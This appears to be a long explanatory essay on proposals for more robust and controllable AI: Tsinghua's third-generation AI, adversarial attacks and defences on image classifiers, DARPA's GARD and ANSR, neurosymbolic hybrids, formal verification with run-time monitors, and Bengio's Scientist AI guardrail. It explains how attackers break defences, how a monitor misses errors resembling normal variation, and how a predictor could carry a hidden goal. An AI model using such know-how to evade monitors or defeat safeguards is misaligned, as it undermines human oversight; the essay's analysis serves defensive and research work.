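Inductive logic programming, symbolic AI's own version of machine learning, gives Zhang and colleagues a good reason to expect knowledge to help. The program searches for a rule that covers the positive examples, excludes the negative ones and agrees with the knowledge people have supplied. The more knowledge it starts with, the fewer rules it has to consider. For example, if a rule for wolves may require any combination of ten features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. If a zoologist adds that seven of the features, including snow, have nothing to do with being a wolf, only 2³ = 8 remain. A handful of pictures may be enough to choose among these eight, none of which involves snow.

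But someone first has to turn the picture into features such as "pointed ears", and symbolic AI has always been bad at this. Zhang and colleagues connect the difficulty to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. The symbols in a program like MYCIN have only a "parasitic" meaning, borrowed from the people who read them. A person's idea of a dog, however, comes mostly from seeing, hearing and handling dogs. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of meaning intrinsic, and they want machines to acquire it.

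The Tsinghua dual-space model is an attempt to combine perception with reasoning. One space holds vectors, which are lists of numbers, for perception, and the other holds symbols for reasoning. An operation called raising uses existing knowledge to turn patterns in the vectors into symbols. A picture would enter as pixels, raising would yield "leg", "head" and "tail", and a rule would conclude "dog". The conclusion would come with reasons, as MYCIN's did, and the symbols would mean something to the machine because its own perception had produced them.

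The human brain shows that perception and reasoning can be fused. People do both without any apparent break between them, can usually explain what they saw, and do not mistake a mountain for a dog because of faint noise in an image. Zhang and colleagues argue that achieving the same fusion in a computer would solve the problems of explainability and robustness at the root.

The Tsinghua researchers draw lessons from IBM's Watson for the symbolic half of their proposal. Watson built much of its knowledge base automatically, by collecting documents from the web and scoring fragments of text. It narrowed each question to about 100 candidate answers, gathered evidence for each one, and weighed the evidence partly by the reliability of its source. Its builders improved how it interpreted questions through 155 live matches against people and 8,000 experiments. MYCIN's builders had to write its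 rules by hand, so a machine that extracts usable knowledge from messy text removes one of the main burdens of the first generation. Relying on web text also gives attackers a new way to plant falsehoods, and scoring sources is only a partial defense.

Raising is the harder of the two tasks, and the group had made only modest progress on it by 2020. One of its systems, Triple-GAN, trains three networks together. A generator produces a fake picture to fit a real label, a classifier predicts a label for a real picture, and a discriminator tries to distinguish these pairs from genuine labelled ones. The classifier improves even when few pictures have labels. Zhang and colleagues infer that the generator has learned the intrinsic meaning of the object. That is a generous interpretation of a network that produces good pictures, and they give no figure for how well the system resists attack.

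Another experiment imitated the way the brain uses only a few neurons at a time. The group built a six-layer network with a penalty that kept most units inactive, and trained it on pictures of people, cars, elephants and birds against simple backgrounds. Some output units came to respond to the outline of a whole face, car, elephant or bird, which was an improvement on responding to patches. Zhang and colleagues point out that the network still could not separate a whole from its parts and sub-parts, and so had not reached the level of symbols.

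Some concepts, such as eating and sleeping, can't be learned by looking, so Zhang and colleagues turn to reinforcement learning, in which a machine acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. The value of a situation is the next reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single reward of 1 that arrives on the third step is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 now. Reinforcement learning worked very well in Go, where the whole board is visible, the rules are fixed and a computer can easily play millions of games. Zhang and colleagues report that performance often drops sharply when information is incomplete or data are scarce, as they are in most settings where a failure would hurt someone.

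It is also not obvious that recognizing an object by its parts would defeat an attacker. In the earlier toy classifier with 100 inputs, an attacker could shift the score by 0.5 by moving each input by 0.05. Suppose we replace it with three detectors, for legs, head and tail, each with its own random pattern of +0.1 and −0.1 weights, and the machine concludes "dog" only if all three fire. The attacker now has to raise three scores at once. On about a quarter of the inputs, the three weights have the same sign, so one movement raises all three scores. On the rest, the weights split two against one, so the best movement raises two scores and lowers the third. Overall, the attacker can raise each score by about 0.25, half of what was possible against a single detector.

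Requiring parts therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it, and a photograph has far more than 100 inputs. Raising is itself a learned function of the pixels, so the symbols that depend on it cannot be trusted until it is free of whatever makes such functions easy to fool. In the dual-space model, this is mostly an assumption, with little explanation of how to achieve it.

### Knowledge as vectors

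The single-space model goes the other way and moves knowledge into the network. Computers are very good at arithmetic on vectors, and most of the mathematics behind deep learning works only on vectors, so Zhang and colleagues propose turning words, sentences and stored facts into vectors too. Their main example is Word2Vec, a method that gives each word a vector by training it to predict the words that appear nearby:

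p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ exp(v_c′ · v_w)

Here w is a word, c is a word near it, and v_w and v_c are their vectors. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and the sum runs over all the words c′ that might have appeared. Suppose the only candidates are "bark", "snow" and "granite", and their products with "dog" are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the formula gives the three words probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the vectors until word pairs that occur together in real text get high probabilities, and as a result words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

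These vectors carry some meaning, and Zhang and colleagues call the space that contains them "quasi-semantic". They also acknowledge that a word loses much of its meaning when it is converted to a vector. In a simple method like Word2Vec, the sentences "a mountain is a dog" and "a mountain is never a dog" count as much the same evidence, because both put "mountain" near "dog". That loss is a problem for anyone who wants to use knowledge to rule out mistakes.

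Translation shows the promise and the limits of the approach. Zhang and colleagues report that neural translation makes fewer errors than older methods, but that it can't be explained, is not robust and sometimes makes serious mistakes. They suggest adding knowledge of language through extra terms in the training formula. The group had tried the same thing with explanation, using topics extracted from text to guide a network that works on pictures and video. In slightly simplified form, the training penalty was

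L = −log p(y | x) + λ × L_I

The first term is small when the network gives the right answer y a high probability. The second, L_I, is small when the network's internal features match the topics that people can understand. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. If λ is zero, the topics have no effect on the network, and if λ is very large, the network will match the topics even when that makes its answer wrong.

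This is the article's most exact statement of how human knowledge would affect a network, but the connection is much looser than a rule in MYCIN. A rule applies whenever its conditions hold, while a penalty only discourages mismatches between features and topics to a degree, because training balances it against accuracy on the available examples. An attacker searches for inputs outside those examples, where training does not guarantee that the network's features match the topics.

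The single-space model also performed poorly on tasks that combine pictures with text. In one test, a system received a diagram, a passage on plate tectonics and a multiple-choice question asking how many types of layer lie below the continental crust, with three possible answers. It picked out keywords, used them to find the relevant regions of the diagram, merged the vectors and chose the nearest answer. Zhang and colleagues reported that performance on such questions was only slightly better than guessing. Later models have performed far better.

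The triple-space model joins the two designs. It places quasi-semantic vectors between raw features and symbols, and information moves up from features to symbols and back down. In the Alps example, the upward path might produce the label "dog". The downward path would then predict legs and fur, and the mismatch would, in principle, expose the error. Zhang and colleagues do not specify how the machine should resolve a conflict between the two paths, which an attacker would want to know.

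### Repairs to deep learning

While these designs remained on paper, the group was building defences for existing networks. Its denoiser is a separate network that cleans a picture before the classifier receives it. It estimates the attacker's noise and subtracts the estimate:

cleaned picture = attacked picture − estimated noise

Earlier denoisers tried to make the cleaned pixels as close as possible to the original pixels. This works for random noise but poorly for adversarial noise, because the small amount left over grows as it passes through the classifier. A disturbance that doubles at each layer is about a thousand times larger after ten layers. The Tsinghua group therefore trained its denoiser to make the cleaned picture and the original produce similar responses near the top of the classifier. The trained denoiser removed part of the attacker's pattern and also added a pattern of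 its own that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

The denoiser won the defence track of a competition at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, and an invitational contest in Las Vegas the following year. It is also practical, because it can be added to a classifier without changing the classifier. But a contest tests a defence only against the attacks entered in it. An attacker who obtains the denoiser can treat it and the classifier as one longer network and compute noise that still causes errors after denoising. The "high-level features" also come from the classifier itself, so despite their name they add no human concepts to the defence.

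A different defence uses several networks and combines their answers. Ordinary ensembles give limited protection because their members are similar, so noise that fools one often fools the rest. The group therefore trained the members to agree on the right answer but disagree about the wrong ones. Suppose two networks each give "mountain" a probability of 0.7. If both give the remaining 0.3 to "dog", an attacker who wants the answer "dog" starts closer to it in both networks. If the second network gives its 0.3 to "lake" instead, the attacker has to change that network's output more.

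The training formula rewards this kind of disagreement. It treats each network's probabilities for the wrong answers as a vector and gives the largest reward when the vectors are at right angles, as (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) are. Zhang and colleagues report that the method made ensembles more robust. Like the denoiser, it adds no information about mountains. The defence is useful because it makes the same error harder to cause in every network, but an attacker with access to all the networks can still compute noise against their combined answer.

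Bayesian learning does offer a way in for human knowledge. It starts with several hypotheses and a prior probability for each, which expresses what people believed before seeing the data. It then applies Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) = α × p(d | h) × p(h)

The probability of hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of d if h is true. The constant α makes the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1. To make a prediction, the method averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its current probability.

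The wolves in the snow make a convenient case. Let one hypothesis be that shape identifies a wolf and the other that snow does, and let a zoologist give them priors of 0.8 and 0.2. If every wolf in the training set stands in snow and no dog does, both hypotheses fit equally well and the data leave these figures unchanged. Now a husky appears in snow. The shape hypothesis puts the chance of a wolf at 0.1 and the snow hypothesis puts it at 0.9:

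0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The system favours "dog", with some doubt, whereas a network that had learned to rely on snow would have answered "wolf". When somebody confirms that the animal is a dog, the probability of the shape hypothesis rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. If a careless expert had reversed the priors, the system would first have given "wolf" a probability of 0.74, and the same feedback would have raised the shape hypothesis only to 0.69. Prior knowledge therefore speeds up learning when it is right but slows it when it is wrong.

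Zhang and colleagues value the method partly because it lets people judge how far to trust a result. The system can pass a doubtful answer to a person. Two difficulties limit the method's use in securing a network. A network with a billion weights has far too many hypotheses to add up, so researchers have to approximate. It is also hard to write "snow is irrelevant" as a prior when no weight in the network stands for snow. The group's own variant, regularised Bayesian inference, partly overcomes these difficulties by placing conditions directly on the updated probabilities, including conditions written in logic. But the expressed doubt protects against an attack only if the surviving hypotheses give different answers for the doctored picture. If they share a weakness, they will all give a wrong answer with high confidence.

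### What the proposal's authors concede

Zhang and colleagues, who do not claim to have solved the problem, write that most defences against adversarial examples are based on experience and that later attacks soon broke many of them. They think one important reason is that deep learning only fits functions and does not understand a task as a person does. They therefore conclude that combining knowledge with data will be an important route to robustness.

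A long record of broken defences is good evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence about its cause. The record would look much the same if every learned system that takes in raw pixels were easy to fool, with or without a symbolic layer on top. For the claim about understanding, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2016 news feature in *Nature* on opening AI's black box. An experiment that added knowledge to a system and measured the effect on attacks would have been stronger evidence.

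Zhang and colleagues are equally open about the limits of the two designs. The dual-space model imitates the brain, but people know very little about how the brain works. They are unsure whether a machine that learned meanings by interacting with the world would learn the same ones humans do, or whether it could be conscious. The single-space model makes good use of computing power but inherits deep learning's basic flaws, and they can't say how far better algorithms would reduce those flaws. Their case for the triple-space model is essentially that it is a hedge, because they don't know which of the two designs will succeed. That is a sensible research strategy, but it gives no assurance that either design leads to a secure machine.

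*Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, the 2023 English version, has a slightly more cautious abstract than the earlier English one. It still calls a new explainable and robust theory necessary, but it "looks toward" a third generation that would combine the two paradigms, whereas the earlier abstract called combining them imperative. The list of aims no longer includes "trustworthy". Seven of the newly cited works concern adversarial attacks and defences, including a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks, which attackers tailor to a particular defence. The reference list includes nothing on large language models, although the article came out a few months after ChatGPT. Slow publication may explain the omission, but the gap leaves the published theory closer to image recognition than to the systems most people now mean by AI.

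### From a research centre to a product

Tsinghua had already created a center to support the idea before the 2020 article appeared. In May 2019 Zhang opened a Center for Fundamental Theories under the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Zhu as its director. According to *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019), by the state news agency Xinhua, the university hoped that research on third-generation AI would build trust and prevent "abuse and malicious behavior of AI models". Xinhua added that researchers needed to leave no room for adversarial examples. Zhu was more cautious and told the agency that progress in fundamental theory is hard to predict.

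Nothing in the designs supports the hope of preventing abuse. Raising, embedding, denoisers and diverse ensembles are meant to make a system give the right answer, or a better-explained one, despite bad luck or interference. Xiao, summarising the English article, likewise takes explainable and robust theory to be the core of the proposal. A fraudster could still use a robust generator to make a convincing fake video.

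RealAI, a Beijing company that sells technology for securing AI systems, then brought the idea to market. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent, lists the company's 2021 platform among notable achievements and says it is based on Zhang's third-generation theory and had technical support from Tsinghua. The platform carries out and defends against attacks on AI, detects deepfakes and supports privacy computing, which lets organisations compute on data without exposing it. The conference says the platform has users in government, finance and critical infrastructure, and keeps their AI systems "safe, reliable, and controllable".

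These services are useful, but it is hard to see what makes them third-generation. The description mentions neither symbolic reasoning nor raising, and all the listed functions could be add-ons to ordinary deep learning. It also gives no test results. A customer might reasonably take "based on the third-generation theory" to mean that the platform has the properties the theory aims at, although the theory's own proponents say that later attacks quickly broke many defences.

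*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay that translates and discusses the public remarks of three Chinese researchers, notes that Zhang is RealAI's chief scientist and so has some incentive to stress the importance of security. That is a reason to want outside tests of the company's product, but it has little bearing on the diagnosis, which anyone with the weights of an image network can check.

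### What Zhang asks of the law

Zhang's public remarks on risk are broader than his technical work. Cui (2022) reported in *Experts* that Zhang, speaking at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2022, said people used to expect machines to become a threat only when their intelligence approached or passed that of humans. Yet he said people seemed to have "started to lose control sooner than expected", while AI was still in its infancy. His examples were biased or false output, attacks on insecure algorithms, and deepfakes. Loss of control in this sense includes much more than a machine resisting its operators, and much of what worried him was the unreliability that his research addresses.

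Besides research, Zhang said developers should assess their systems scientifically during development and have them closely monitored. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that in the same period he distinguished *lanyong* (滥用), or deliberate misuse, from *wuyong* (误用), literally "mistaken use", which the essay translates as accidents. He wanted mandatory governance through "legal constraints and public opinion supervision" to deal with misuse, and rigorous evaluation, "full-process supervision" of research, development and use, and remedies prepared in advance to deal with accidents. At the time he saw little danger of people using AI to make weapons and was more concerned about deepfake fraud.

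So Zhang does not rely on technology alone even for accidents, the hazard closest to his own research. Evaluation requires somebody to set the standard and somebody with the authority to hold back a system that fails it. A more explainable machine would be easier to evaluate and a more robust one would pass more often, but neither improvement would replace the evaluator.

Zhang also thinks people should not hope for complete control. If they want machines to become intelligent, he says in the essay's translation, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", and must allow them some freedom and initiative. This is slightly at odds with a platform that promises controllable AI. The two are compatible if "controllable" means that people can set limits and step in, as an employer does with an employee, but not if it means that the machine will never do anything unexpected. Zhang is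 blunter about machines more intelligent than people, saying that humans would lose control of them and that they should be restricted and regulated.

He has said less about large language models. The essay reports his speculation that fully aligning one with humans would require giving it self-awareness, which he considers unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. Elsewhere he has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness. He uses different Chinese terms in each case, so it would be unfair to call the statements contradictory, but together they suggest that he does not expect perfect alignment and would be nervous about what achieving it required. In 2024 the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed him about China's shortage of computing power. Du's summary, in *How can China leverage its strengths in AI development?*,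 lists the same four elements as the 2020 article: data, knowledge, computing power and algorithms. No comparable statement on language models by Zhu or RealAI has been found.

Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of Fangcun AI, a Chinese third-party AI safety company, has more recently argued for building security into AI systems. He told Global Times (2026) that safety research relies too much on finding vulnerabilities in a finished product and then fixing them. He argued that new weaknesses appear as models become more capable and that some models can already carry out attacks autonomously, so waiting for damage could have very serious consequences. Dong is probably the "Dong Y P" whom Zhang and colleagues cite as first author of the momentum attack, since the name and field both match. If so, his years of breaking image classifiers give him good reason to hold this view.

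But Dong was comparing design with repair, and a law can require good design as easily as it can punish bad results. His remarks don't support the idea that engineers should act before legislators. No statement has been found in which Zhang, Zhu or RealAI says that technical means should take precedence over regulation. The closest is Zhang's remark at Wuzhen, paraphrased by Cui, that people should give the AI industry liberty and autonomy to develop in the right direction, but he also asked for assessment and close monitoring in the same speech.

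## Other cases for security through a new kind of AI

Others wanted a successor to deep learning before Zhang's group did. DARPA, which had funded much of symbolic AI, was describing a "third wave" about three years before the Tsinghua article appeared. Other researchers, many of them in Britain and Canada, care less about what goes into a machine and want a mathematical argument that it will stay within set limits.

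### DARPA's three waves

John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, set out the agency's view in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. Launchbury divides intelligence into perceiving, learning, reasoning, and abstracting, which means carrying knowledge from one level to another. The first wave of AI is handcrafted knowledge. Launchbury's example is TurboTax, for which tax lawyers and accountants turned the American tax code into rules. Such a program reasons well about its own subject but perceives almost nothing and can't learn.

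A desert race exposed the weakness in 2004, when DARPA challenged teams to send driverless cars along about 150 miles of dirt track. No car got further than eight miles. Their vision systems could not tell whether a dark shape was a shadow or a rock. *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides by Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, adds that the cars followed their satellite waypoints very accurately but missed obstacles or detected imaginary ones. A year later five cars finished, using probabilistic methods to learn the terrain from sensor data.

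Statistical learning of this sort, which includes deep learning, is DARPA's second wave. In Launchbury's geometric explanation, photographs of one face form a clump in the space of all possible photographs, tangled with the clumps for other faces. The layers of a network stretch and squash this space until the clumps separate. Launchbury calls the results "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In one of his examples, a network mistook a panda for a gibbon after an attack like the one on the Alps photograph. Microsoft had to withdraw Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, after 24 hours because people had deliberately fed it offensive messages.

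In the third wave, contextual adaptation, systems would build explanatory models of what they encounter. Handwriting is the clearest example. An ordinary network may need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read digits well. A program that models how a hand moves across the page can instead look for the movement that best explains the marks, and may need only one or two examples of each digit. This might also help against attack, although Launchbury doesn't make the point. No movement of a pen produces faint noise all over the page, so the noise should count about equally against every digit. Handwriting is a favourable case, however, because one simple process makes all the marks, whereas nobody has a comparable model of everything that might appear in front of a car.

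Launchbury and Zhang identify the same faults, including vulnerability to doctored pictures, and both expect to fix them by combining the first two approaches. But Zhang defines the result mainly by its ingredients (knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power), while DARPA defines it by what it can do. A huge network that adapted to new situations and gave true reasons for its answers would meet DARPA's definition even if nobody had given it any written knowledge. Launchbury also expects the waves to overlap. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs searched code for vulnerabilities, had just convinced him that first-wave methods were still very relevant.

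### What DARPA got for its money

In September 2018 DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign to spend more than $2 billion over several years on "new and existing programs". Its aims ranged from common-sense reasoning to vetting a security clearance within a week. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* now marks the campaign as complete, yet still describes third-wave AI in the future tense. Three programmes bear directly on security.

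DARPA (2019) launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) with the example of an altered stop sign that a car's vision system read as a 45 mph speed limit. According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defences worked only against particular attacks, and nobody had a comprehensive theory of the weakness. The programme's researchers released a toolbox of attacks and defences, a set of images for testing physical patches that fool object detectors, and a collection of sample defences. They also built Armory, which DARPA (2021) describes as a testbed for repeatable tests of defences against known attacks.

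GARD was winding down by 2024. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek credits it with "state-of-the-art defenses", some of which went to the Pentagon's AI office. That falls short of the guarantee in the programme's name. Its most lasting product may be better ways to find out that a defence fails. These are useful because weak testing was part of the reason earlier defences were brittle, according to the Pentagon's budget documents. Little of this required a third wave of AI, since the released tools are for testing and protecting ordinary machine learning.

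DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and tried to change how networks learn, so that each answer would come with reasons. Prabhakar's slides describe a system that would identify a cat by its fur, whiskers and claws, so that a user could tell when the system would fail. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and others involved in the programme reported that people preferred answers with explanations to answers without them. But explanations improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder performance.

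The programme closest to Zhang's idea is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), for which DARPA (2022) invited proposals on the grounds that data-driven systems lack robustness while symbolic systems cannot cope with real-world uncertainty. DARPA also argues, more practically, that when testers find a fault in a network, engineers can only retrain it, which may not remove the fault, or add a monitor that switches to a safe fallback. A brittle network may trigger the fallback so often that the mission fails. DARPA hypothesises that a system able to acquire symbolic knowledge and reason with it would be robust and would give people evidence for assessing its safety.

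Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* gives ANSR's budget as $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, when the programme was probably near its end. The total of about $47 million is small compared with AI Next. ANSR is evidence that the Pentagon took the idea seriously, but it does not yet show that the idea works, because DARPA's programme page states the hypothesis without reporting any test of it.

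### Ways of joining networks to symbols

ANSR belongs to neurosymbolic AI, which covers any system that joins neural networks to symbolic rules, logic or search. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, who had worked on such systems for about twenty years, also used the wave metaphor in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020). They argue that networks learn well from noisy data, while logic gives people a precise language for stating what they know and deriving what follows. They propose that engineers translate knowledge into a network, train it, and then extract a symbolic description of what it has learned, which people could inspect and correct. The extraction has to be faithful, or people will be correcting a description that the network does not follow. Zhang's plan to put knowledge into vectors includes much less on how to extract it.

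Gary Marcus, a psychologist, argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) for a hybrid that has abstract knowledge, can reason, and keeps an internal model of the situation it is dealing with. He based his case on a weakness in neural networks that he had been demonstrating since the 1990s. Suppose a simple network is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers using only even examples, such as 0010 and 1110. A person who sees these examples will guess the rule and copy 0111 correctly, but the network typically outputs 0110. The correct last digit was 0 in every example, so the network learned to output 0 there. The last input was also always 0, so changing its weight made no difference to the penalty, and training never adjusted it. A symbolic program that returns x, whatever x is, would copy 0111 correctly without any training examples.

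An engineer can fix this fault by making all four digits share the same weights, so that whatever the network learns about the first digit also applies to the last. A defender of deep learning would call that a better network, but Marcus has long counted such techniques as built-in knowledge. Much of the argument over hybrids is about how to classify them. Marcus's disagreement with Zhang is more substantial, because Zhang hopes that meaningful symbols will emerge from perception, whereas Marcus wants operations on variables in the machine from the start.

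"Hybrid" is a loose term. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrid systems into six types, which are roughly as follows.

| How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbols go in and come out, and a network does everything between | A neural translator, with words at both ends |
| A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, whose tree search used networks to rate moves and positions |
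| A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons with them | A system that lists the objects in a picture and then works out by rule whether any cube is left of the ball |
| A symbolic program produces the examples from which a network learns | A network that learned to integrate formulas from problems that algebra software had generated |
| Rules shape the network's structure or its training penalty | A network that incurs a penalty for labelling something a dog but not an animal |
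| A network calls a symbolic reasoner while it works | A language model that passes a hard sum to an algebra program |

Neural translators and most chatbots fit the first row, so the label "neurosymbolic" is by itself very little evidence of security. Security depends on whether the neural or the symbolic part has final control over the output. AlphaGo could not play an illegal move, however badly its networks judged the position, because its search generated moves from the rules of Go. It had no similar guarantee that its moves were good, and it lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol. Where a network supplies the symbols, as in Zhang's dual-space model, the network's mistakes carry over when the rules are applied.

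### A proof about a tank

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely written specification. It extends to other machines the kind of small, exact guarantee that the rules of Go provide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes applying it to powerful AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Zhang wants the machine to understand what it is doing, but this scheme does not require that as long as the proof is sound.

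A water tank illustrates the method. The specification requires the level to stay between 4 and 6 metres. In the world model, users lower the level by 0.1 to 0.3 metres a minute, the pump raises it by 0.5 metres a minute when it is on, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres. The controller reads the sensor once a minute. If the reading is below 5 metres, it runs the pump for the next minute; otherwise it leaves the pump off.

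The claim is that a level that starts between 4.6 and 5.5 metres never leaves that range. If the pump is on, the reading was below 5, so the true level was below 5.1, and it rises by between 0.2 and 0.4. If the pump is off, the true level was at least 4.9, and it falls by between 0.1 and 0.3. After a minute, therefore:

pump on: 4.6 + 0.2 = 4.8 ≤ level < 5.1 + 0.4 = 5.5

pump off: 4.9 − 0.3 = 4.6 ≤ level ≤ 5.5 − 0.1 = 5.4

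Either way the level is still in the range, so the same argument applies to every later minute. The level also moves in only one direction between readings, so it can't leave the range and return before the next reading.

The range from 4.6 to 5.5 is a simple certificate. It takes some thought to find but only two lines of arithmetic to check, and the check is just as valid if the controller came from an untrusted AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British programme built around the same ideas, relies on certificates being easier to check than to find. For complicated systems, an AI would search for the certificate, perhaps by training a second network to serve as one, and a small trusted program would check it.

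If the sensor's float sticks at 4.8 metres, the controller runs the pump every minute, the level rises by at least 0.2 metres each time, and the tank passes 6 metres within seven minutes. The proof is still valid, but its premise about the sensor is now false, and no further mathematics about the controller could have revealed that.

### Whether the model is true, and who writes the specification

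Engineers have two good replies about the sensor. The first is to leave a margin. The same proof works for any sensor error up to 0.6 metres, so the tank can tolerate a much worse sensor than the one in the model. The second is run-time monitoring, which Ammann includes in the programme. A monitor compares incoming observations with the world model and raises an alarm when they disagree. If the pump runs for two minutes, the true level must rise by at least 0.4 metres, so the reading should rise by at least 0.2 metres even if the first and last readings are each off by 0.1. A stuck float would show no rise, and the alarm would sound while the water was still below 5.7 metres.

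A float that slips gradually is harder to detect. If its reading falls behind the true level by 0.05 metres a minute, the monitor registers only slightly heavier water use, which the model allows. After half an hour the reading would still be about 5 metres, while the water would be at about 6.5. Monitoring can therefore detect many false world models, but not those whose errors resemble ordinary variation.

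A different problem is that the specification can leave out something people care about. A controller that kept the tank at 5 metres by pumping in sewage would satisfy this one. People can add a requirement for water quality, but only if they think of it, and for a general-purpose agent the list of such requirements has no obvious end. DARPA faces the same difficulty. In its *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the ANSR manager Alvaro Velasquez defines trust as confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified task", but DARPA's definition of a trustworthy system requires it to be predictable with respect to "some specification".

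Ammann accepts that as AI takes over proof, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme funds tools to help people write specifications and find the cases they have missed. It also funds research on how the people affected could decide what level of risk is acceptable. A specification might, for instance, cap the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Mathematics can show whether a system stays under the cap, but not who should set it or how high it should be.

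It is also doubtful that the method could ever cover a general agent. A world model for a chatbot that advises millions of people would have to include those people. Dalrymple's original answer was a gatekeeper. The general AI would produce a narrower system, such as a controller for a power grid, which would be used only if it had a valid proof. Nobody would have to verify the general AI itself. This is a sensible way round the problem, but it doesn't work for medical advice, essays or anything else without a formal specification.

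The strongest evidence for verification comes from ordinary software. In DARPA's HACMS programme, expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the verified components held up. One of these components was a small operating-system core called seL4. Ammann concedes that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with system size. The hope is that AI will change this, because it has become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check.

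### How the British programme changed course

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI. When Dalrymple launched the programme in 2024, one aim was for successful demonstrations to help build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through gatekeepers.

ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. Shortly before applications closed, it abandoned a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the mathematical toolkit. It also dropped a planned round of demonstrations on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this was because progress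 had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now send their control signals over the internet. A firewall suits the method well because its specification covers which messages may pass, and it interacts mostly with other software. But the programme has largely moved from proving that AI is safe to using AI to prove that other things are safe. Its original goal failed because a gatekeeper gives little protection if a competitor releases an equally powerful model without one, a problem that no proof could have solved.

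### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is also pursuing a different sort of guarantee. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger of losing control of AI to how chatbots are trained. Developers first train a chatbot to imitate people, who have goals, and then reward it for answers that people like. Either stage could give it aims that no designer chose. The paper's alternative, Scientist AI, would contain a neural network that only estimates how probable statements are.

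Its training data would distinguish "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe". Suppose the second statement starts with a probability of 0.5. If an engineer would write it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, the engineer's report raises the statement's probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If a salesman would write it with probability 0.9 in either case, the salesman's report leaves the statement's probability at 0.5. A network that only imitated text would learn to repeat the sentence whichever of them wrote it.

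The training would also never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. If the system needs to act, separate, auditable code proposes the action, and the predictor estimates how much the action would raise the odds of harm compared with doing nothing. A guardrail blocks the action if that estimate is above a threshold.

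In simplified form, the central theorem is:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among all possible predictors that fit the data about equally well, R is the largest share that would be dangerous before training favours any, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. Suppose a disaster would require the predictor to underrate the danger on 20 separate questions, and a random predictor has a one in ten chance of doing so on each. If these errors are independent, R is 10⁻²⁰. Even if training made such predictors a billion times more common, the probability of getting one would be 10⁻¹¹.

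The strength of the result depends almost entirely on C. A single hidden goal could produce all 20 errors together, and training might favour networks that contain one. If C were 10²⁰, the theorem's upper bound on the probability would be 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues reply that training contains no signal that rewards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. That is a good reason to expect a smaller C than in ordinary training, but the theorem assumes that C is small and does not prove it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee.

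Scientist AI and third-generation AI cover almost entirely different risks. Zhang is concerned mainly with error and attack, whereas Bengio and colleagues address loss of control and leave out misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes and adversarial queries. They also measure safety against what the available data support, so the guardrail could miss a hazard that is absent from the data, much as the proof missed the stuck float.

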